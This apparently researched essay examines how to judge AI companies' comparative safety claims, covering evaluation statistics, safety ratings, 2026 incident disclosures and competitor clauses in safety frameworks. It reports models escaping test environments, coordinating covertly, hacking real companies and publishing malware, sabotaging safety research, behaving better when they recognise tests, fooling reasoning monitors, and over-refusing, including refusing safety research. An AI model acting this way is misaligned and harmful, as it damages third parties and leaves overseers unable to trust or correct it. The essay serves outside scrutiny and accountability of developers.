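| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
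| Questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered correctly | 900 | 400 |
| Not answered correctly | 100 | 600 |
| Share of those it guessed at | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 66 |

On questions it can't answer correctly, Model X guesses over five times as often as Model Y, yet it gives fewer wrong answers in total. To decide whether to believe an answer, a person needs to know what share of the answers a model gives are wrong, which is about 6% for X (59 of 959) and 14% for Y (66 of 466). The firm's rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it can't answer correctly.

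The models' effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers, also differed. Artificial Analysis ran Astra and Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. More effort might make a model better at detecting gaps in its knowledge, or more likely to guess, so part of the gap in results could come from the settings. Running each model at several settings would show how much. The gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 is easier to interpret because both ran at maximum, though one company's "maximum" may not mean the same amount of work as another's.

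### What can spoil a comparison

A developer has an advantage on any test it designed or used during training. Even if the model never trains on the test itself, engineers who see the results every week will fix whatever it measures, while rivals' models take it for the first time. Transformer describes a possible example, in which OpenAI gave Astra a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems, under conditions like those that had led OpenAI's agents to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra cheated 0.0% of the time. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, thought that a fall from a high rate to about zero suggested that OpenAI had patched particular behaviours and left the underlying tendency in place. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret until the models are on sale.

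An AI judge may also give higher scores to models that reason the way it does. Anthropic acknowledges this possible bias in a test where Opus 4.7 graded Claude models on how well they followed the company's principles, but doesn't think the effect was large. Petri reduces such bias by averaging the scores of three judges. If Opus 4.7 scored Claude models 0.3 points too high and the other two judges were accurate, Claude's average would be only 0.1 points too high. The in-house audit in September had a single judge, Mythos 5, which was also one of the models compared. It did not rank itself first, but people should still regrade a sample of any AI judge's work.

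Some tests compare a bare model with a finished product, which may include filters, hidden instructions and even a second model. When the filters on Fable 5.1 detect a risky request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 took over in 23% of the runs on Gray Swan's benchmark. The switch made little difference there, because attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs Opus 4.8 handled and 0.07% of those Fable 5.1 handled itself.

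The substitution decided the result of another Gray Swan test, which used Shade, an attacking program that refines its attacks as it goes. Anthropic published Shade results for Claude models only. In coding tasks, with the special protections off, the original version of Shade succeeded in 9.3% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% against Opus 5. A stronger version reversed the order, succeeding in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. But every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 in the second test got through Opus 4.8. The totals matter to someone choosing a product, but they are weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, which resisted all the attacks in the 2,826 requests it answered directly. They also show how much a score depends on the attacker, since Fable 5.1 had looked almost invulnerable on the fixed set of attacks.

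A weak model can look safer than a more capable one because its harmful attempts fail more often. Suppose one model attempts a forbidden hack in 10% of runs and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, so it does damage in 8% of runs. A weaker model attempts the hack in 20% of runs but succeeds in only 10% of its attempts, so it does damage in 2% of runs. A test that counts only damage favours the weaker model, even though that model attempts the hack twice as often. Its next version may attempt the hack just as often and succeed more, so a tester should count attempts and successes separately.

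A model can also look safe by refusing to answer. One that refused everything would get a perfect score on any test that counts only harmful answers. In its half of the 2025 exercise, OpenAI found that Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced false statements but also made the models less useful. A fair comparison therefore includes harmless requests and reports how often each model refuses them. Some refusals also hinder safety work. When the UK institute asked Claude models to help with AI safety research, Mythos 5 partly refused in 7.2% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 18.1%.

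### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it may be the hardest of these problems to fix. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score is too good. If one model suspects tests more often than another, their ranking may also be wrong. Suppose two models both misbehave 10% of the time when they suspect nothing, and never when they suspect a test. The first recognises 90% of tests and the second recognises 40%. The first will misbehave in 1% of tests and the second in 6%, although they would behave identically in ordinary use.

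In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that it also often showed awareness of being tested. Apollo concluded, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence either way.

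For the June card, the UK institute used new methods to make its test scenarios more realistic, and Mythos 5 never mentioned the possibility of a test in the main scenarios. However, when the institute showed it pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an imitation, it told them apart correctly 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. The new methods also needed special access from Anthropic, which supplied the probabilities that its model assigned to certain words. An outsider could use these methods to compare Claude with Gemini only if Google gave the same access.

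Awareness of being tested doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Anthropic altered the internal workings of Mythos 5 to make it less suspicious that it was being tested, and saw no dramatic change in how it acted. A model can also mistake real surroundings for a test. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026, a model kept stating that it was in a simulation while it attacked systems on the real internet. So a tester can't just discard the runs in which a model mentions a test and trust the rest. A better check is to run the same comparison at several levels of realism and see whether the ranking holds.

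The UK institute's other June result shows how much a model's behavior can depend on a test's starting point. Mythos 5 never sabotaged safety research on its own. The institute then gave models a transcript in which they appeared to have begun the sabotage already. Mythos 5 actively continued it in 14% of cases, Mythos Preview in 2%, and Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in 1% each. By this measure Mythos 5, which had tied for first place on Petri, was the worst of the four. The institute cautioned that models may never face such a situation in ordinary use.

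### How many runs a fair test needs

Even a well-designed test can show a gap between two models by chance. Suppose a company runs its own model and a rival's 400 times each. Its model misbehaves in 12 runs (3%) and the rival's in 20 (5%). The company could advertise 40% less misbehaviour, but the difference is only 2 percentage points, and the margin of error is larger than that.

The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if someone repeated the test, is

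√(0.03 × 0.97 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.0138, or about 1.4 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.7 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points. It includes zero, so the test has not shown a difference. The company's model could be almost 5 points better than the rival's or slightly worse.

A larger test could settle the matter. If the true rates are 3% and 5%, a test with 400 runs per model has only about a 30% chance of detecting the gap. Statisticians usually aim for 80%, which requires

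(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500 runs per model.

With 45 bad runs in 1,500 against 75 in 1,500, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 points and exclude zero.

Testers need far more runs to compare models on rarer behaviour. They would need about 15,600 runs per model to detect a difference between rates of 0.3% and 0.5%. Even if a model misbehaves in none of 400 independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about 0.75%, or 7,500 cases in a million conversations.

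These figures assume that every run gives new information, which is often untrue. A tester who runs 40 scenarios ten times each has 400 runs, but a model may behave much the same way each time a scenario is repeated. If it behaves identically every time, the 400 runs give no more information than 40 would, and the margin in the example grows from 2.7 points to about 8.6. Adding scenarios therefore usually reduces the margin more than adding repetitions.

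Testing many behaviours at once creates false alarms. If a tester compared two identical models on 40 separate measures, about two would show a "significant" difference by chance. A company that publishes only the differences that favour its own model can make it look safer than an equally safe rival. Testers can prevent this by naming the main measure before they start.

Finding no difference between two models doesn't prove that they are equally safe, because a small test can miss even a large gap. A company that wants to say its model is "no worse" than a rival's must state in advance how much worse it would tolerate and then rule out a gap that large, as drug makers do in non-inferiority trials. In the 400-run example, the rival's model could be as much as 4.7 points worse, so its maker could not claim that it is within 3 points of the winner.

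## Claims about a company: practices, ratings and incidents

Outsiders can check how a company's models behave more easily than they can check whether the company takes more care than its rivals. They can read its promises in full, but they usually learn of its failures only if the company reports them.

| What to compare | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Written commitments | The published safety framework and the changes between versions |
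| Whether the company kept them | Some breaches, such as a missing system card, but not a skipped internal test |
| Outside review | Published reviews, though often not who paid or how much the company let the reviewer see |
| Security | Very little, because companies rarely publish details |
| Governance | The formal structure and some policies, but few of the actual decisions |
| Spending on safety | Almost nothing that they could compare between companies |
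| Incidents | Those that the company, a victim or a tester makes public |

Some broken promises are easy to spot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Other failings become public only through staff or journalists. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company.

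### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

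Anthropic came first in the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, with 2.66 points, a C+. It had scored 2.64 in the July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) and 2.67 in the December edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which used the same grading system. Between the last two editions, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, and the company dropped from fourth place to seventh.

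Converting the grades for each area back into points shows roughly where Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from. The two companies tie on risk assessment and existential safety. Anthropic is ahead by 0.4 points on safety frameworks, 0.7 on current harms, 1.0 on governance and 0.6 on information sharing, so governance and information sharing account for almost 60% of its lead. Someone who worries mainly about humans losing control of AI would have little reason to prefer either company, since both got a D+ for existential safety, the best grade any company received in that area.

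The index depends on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It does not grade how well companies protect their models' weights, because companies disclose too little. Some of its indicators are also only loosely connected with safety. For example, the index records whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, though a careful company could decline to do both.

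One of the seven reviewers accused companies of "safety-washing", which meant promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks were marginal. The index might encourage such claims.

### How SaferAI scores the promises

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, wrote the December 2025 paper on safety frameworks. Its researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and ignored everything else the companies had published. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process, and each of these four groups counts for a quarter of the total.

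A framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment on each criterion. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. For example, Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, while most of the other companies scored 0%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit.

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. They accept that their standard is aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop these practices.

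A high score does not show that a company keeps its promises, or that the promises are good ones. A developer could get full marks for setting a danger threshold and still set it too high to catch anything. The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which contained a promise to pause that the company has since dropped. SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third with 24%. The paper discloses this, but readers should allow for possible bias.

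### Whether the ratings agree

Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) | SaferAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% |

The two ratings put the five companies in the same order, except for Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI scores Meta one percentage point higher, which it attributes to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. It says Google relies more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a third rating that also considers research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

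This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratings are not independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. The two organizations also read many of the same company documents, so a company that writes good documents will do well in both ratings.

Anthropic's first place in SaferAI's paper also depends on how the four groups are weighted. OpenAI scored higher in two of them, and Anthropic's one-point lead comes from governance, where it scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. If governance counted half as much as each of the other groups, OpenAI would lead 33% to 32%.

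Both ratings put Anthropic first, but neither gives it a high mark: a C+ in one and 34% in the other.

### When someone checks a company's own account

Raters mostly read documents, but a few reviewers have tested a company's reasoning. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

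METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Part of the evidence was an internal survey on the use of the model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that the argument left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

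METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version and wrote a second review to cover the changes. A company's safety conclusion can therefore be right even when the report supporting it is inadequate, but outsiders who see only the report can't tell when that is the case.

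Anthropic found a more serious problem with the February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its next Risk Report, in August, that the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. The filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers the filters were meant to stop.

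The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search them, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in the real world. But it wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed, and it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

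The Next Web adds that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have had no such gap, or may not have looked for one.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by several of its models, which had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed test environment and had then got into the platform's live systems. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating covertly before the attack. According to a letter by the Democratic congressman Greg Casar (2026), an OpenAI team had noticed the unauthorised communication in late May but nobody had escalated it. OpenAI then quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. It published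 a full technical report on 26 August.

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It also used stolen credentials to get into a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it identified the target as real.

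Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Meta and Google had incidents too. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* covered Meta's in August. The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its model had entered real systems during tests. xAI does not appear to have disclosed any such break-in. The complaints against it concern what people did with Grok, including making sexual images of children. The institute's reviewers gave xAI an F on current harms for this. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, though it had answered every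 earlier one.

Anthropic ended its July post with a comparative safety claim. It praised OpenAI for publishing but called its own incidents "quite different" for four reasons: it had found them through a proactive review, its models had gone through an open connection rather than breaking out, the fault lay more in the set-up than in the models, and its newest model had stopped on its own. The point about the open connection still stands. The review was proactive in that no victim had complained, but OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it.

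Anthropic weakened the other two points on 9 September. It now judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also said that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In June, it had described Mythos 5 as better aligned than other developers' models.

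### What 141,006 test runs add

A count of break-ins, like a count of chatbot harms, is hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, which here is the number of test runs. Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in July and that the three incidents involved six of them, or about one run in 23,500.

That rate is hard to use. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, tests and period the 141,006 runs covered. Anthropic chose runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the connection may have been open in only some of them. If it was open in 1,000, the rate would be 6 in 1,000. The total also mixes older models with newer ones, so it gives no rate for any single model.

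Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later the company disclosed a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as serious. By then it knew of seven bad runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than the July one. Almost all of the drop came from adding transcripts in which a break-in was much less likely, not from Claude becoming safer. A fair comparison between developers would count only runs where a model had a real opportunity to break in, and would report each model separately.

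### Why the lab that reports less can look safer

A company that searches thoroughly for its own failures will have more of them to report. If lab A has 10 incidents in a year and lab B has 20, but A is much better at finding them, A could report more incidents than B despite having fewer.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share the lab finds | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents it reports | 8 | 4 |
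| Incidents it misses | 2 | 16 |

Lab B has twice as many incidents as Lab A but looks twice as safe. If B started finding 80% of its incidents, as A does, it would report 16 the next year without having become more dangerous. A company that expects the public to compare raw counts therefore has a reason not to look for incidents.

Victims can't be relied on to correct the count of incidents. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. The earliest of the four incidents went undiscovered for about seven months. These cases became public because Anthropic searched for them, so its longer list is weak evidence that it had more break-ins than its rivals, and no evidence that it had fewer.

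Anyone who knew what share of incidents each lab finds could correct the figures by dividing the number reported by that share:

8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 for lab A, and 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 for lab B.

Labs can estimate what share of incidents their monitors catch by planting fake ones in their records and counting how many the monitors flag. Anthropic did something similar when it ran new monitors on its real incidents. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation. The wider search, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, may have missed incidents for the same reason.

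Two separate searches can also give an estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. Suppose an outside auditor finds five incidents at each lab. At A, four of the five are among the eight that the lab had already found. At B, only one is among the lab's four. The estimated total is the lab's count times the auditor's, divided by the number that both found:

8 × 5 ÷ 4 = 10 for lab A, and 4 × 5 ÷ 1 = 20 for lab B.

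With numbers this small the estimate is rough. It will also be too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious cases.

Companies would also need to count incidents in the same way. Four of Anthropic's seven bad runs attacked the same company, and Anthropic counted them as one incident, but another developer could have counted four. A common reporting duty would set the definition of an incident, the deadline for reporting it and the details that every developer must give, including how many runs it searched and how. The United States has no such system yet, but Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, that the administration's AI task force had ordered work on incident reporting.

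Reporting duties would not reveal incidents that a company never finds, so outside audits matter too. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth incident while preparing records for METR, before the review had begun. Its agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic went further in October and gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own staff.

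The institute's experts found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited the independence of their outside testers. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord. But an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it, and comparing companies would still require auditors to search equally hard at each one.

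## Claims that rivals' weaker safeguards leave little added risk

A company can admit that its safeguards are imperfect, or that it plans to relax them, and still argue that this will do little harm because a rival's safeguards are weaker. Several frontier developers have included this marginal-risk claim in their safety frameworks as a competitor clause.

The same reasoning applies to virus research. A laboratory adds less danger by studying a virus that several others already study than by starting work on a new one. Williams and colleagues draw this comparison in their October 2025 critique of competitor clauses, and add that research on dangerous viruses, unlike frontier AI development, is strictly regulated.

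### What the clauses allow

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, reviewed the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models as a baseline. OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, was the most explicit. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards against that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

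The last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, allows a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. Preventing such a drop would depend on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

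The other companies bring rivals in less directly. These were their terms in October 2025:

| Company | How other models affect the decision |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It may lower the recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | It treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
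| Microsoft | It considers how much a model helps beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can say that an attacker would have succeeded without its model. Neither model then counts as critical, even though attackers now have two ways to carry out the attack. When Meta publishes a model's weights, it can also make Microsoft's next model appear to add less risk, because Microsoft compares its models with the tools already available.

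Companies often rewrite these clauses, so the date of the version matters. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, kept the narrower one about security, and issued another version of the framework in 2026.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made only a narrow exception for responding to competitors' behavior. The company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but only in consultation with government authorities. This could apply, for example, if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it.

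In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, which had applied only when the other developer was a bad actor about to cause a catastrophe. The new version applied when another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

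Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained this clause, but as an exception to a firm promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

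Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, doesn't include that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit the company to meeting the industry standard on its own. The old clause let Anthropic drop below a high standard if a rival behaved badly. Anthropic no longer needs that permission because the high standard now binds it only in certain situations. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

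What Anthropic recommends for all developers differs most from what it plans to do itself when a model could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model show that even a malicious insider with full access could not use it to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require controls on the chief executive too. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish the findings.

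Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back but no single developer can bring that about. It argues that if a company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

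Anthropic's argument depends on how much the chance of a catastrophe would change if a careful company stopped, which nobody knows. For example, the chance might be 10% while a careful company and a careless one both continue. If the careful company stops and the careless one takes the lead, the chance might rise to 12%, and Anthropic would be right. It might also fall to 8%, because there would be one fewer dangerous model and less of a race.

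The argument also assumes that the danger from rivals would exist anyway. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's long commentary on the company's August 2026 report, describes several ways Anthropic speeds up other developers. Those developers train models on Claude's outputs and use Claude in their own research, Anthropic's ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the field. Suppose rivals' models carry a 10% risk now but would carry only 8% if Anthropic had never existed, and Anthropic's own models add one percentage point. Anthropic's contribution is then three points, but a comparison with today's rivals counts only one because it leaves out the two points Anthropic added to their risk.

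In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on its own so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause it used to promise went further and covered development as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for slowing down but still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But after pausing releases, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that competition leaves a company no choice about when to release a model.

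### What Anthropic must now show

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets requirements for using a marginal-risk argument. They apply if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other systems pose much of that risk anyway. Its Risk Report must then compare its models' current and future abilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also describe the benefits of keeping its models or building better ones, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

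Anthropic doesn't have to quantify the risk it adds. It also doesn't have to consider what would happen if every rival used the same argument, although it has approached that question in another way in its Risk Reports.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This check is useful, but it applies only if someone first decides that the comparison with rivals played a major role, and the policy contains no test for this.

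An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct obliges Anthropic to do more:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
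| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall standard, and delay as needed until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

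These commitments can only raise Anthropic's safeguards, whereas OpenAI's clause allows OpenAI to lower its own. But neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies when even one careless rival is close behind, which is the case the collective action argument is about. In that case, Anthropic can't be sure of its lead, and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

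A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In July the company ruled out one borderline case, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace is steady because research has become harder in other ways. Anthropic excluded this case because such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. The commentator thezvi worries more generally that developers will adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which defeats the purpose of agreeing on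 it beforehand.

Anthropic has since told investors that it has met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a prospectus amendment of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. If a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic's obligation to delay now depends on how close and how careful its rivals are, which it has to judge largely from outside.

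### What the Risk Reports relied on

Anthropic's Risk Reports have discussed marginal risk, but the company doesn't seem to have relied on it to justify a decision. For each danger, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considered both the risk its systems added to the risk from other developers' systems and what it called "absolute" risk, which it defined, unusually, as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This test is demanding because a company can't pass it by pointing to rivals with worse practices.

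In February Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage by its models, from automated research and from the two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat as low or very low. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business allowed it to do useful things. Because it rated the risks so low, it did not need to argue that rivals would impose them anyway.

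The August report appears to have done the same. According to thezvi's review, it again covers both kinds of risk and concludes that the benefits outweigh the costs. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic still considered the risks of the most serious harms low, though higher than before. The special terms for marginal-risk arguments apply only when risk across the industry is high, so they would not have applied at these ratings.

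Much therefore depends on what "low" means. The labels have no strict definitions that thezvi knows of, and thezvi would have been inclined to call the risk from misaligned models "medium". Without an agreed boundary between "low" and "high", the board and the trust may not learn that their approval is needed until someone chooses to call the risk "high".

### Judging a rival from outside

Before a company can safely relax its safeguards because of a rival, it must determine that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues examine these three judgements in turn. The companies' frameworks don't explain how they would make any of them.

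A company that overestimates a rival's model may weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. Even an outside reviewer with good access may disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. A competitor would usually have only press releases, papers and system cards, which may exaggerate what a model can do or report test results that are not comparable.

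Rivals may also have models that nobody outside has seen. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release. Until Anthropic disclosed it, a competitor judging the company by its public models would have underestimated what it had.

When a company compares its safeguards with a rival's, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the rival's. Developers keep some protections secret for commercial or security reasons, and others can't be detected from a model's answers. Two companies can also get equally good results with different techniques, so a missing filter does not prove that a model is unprotected. Companies can be badly wrong even about their own protections, so they should not be confident about a competitor's. Anthropic, for example, took about eleven months to discover that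 its biological-weapons filters were not running on its contractors' platforms.

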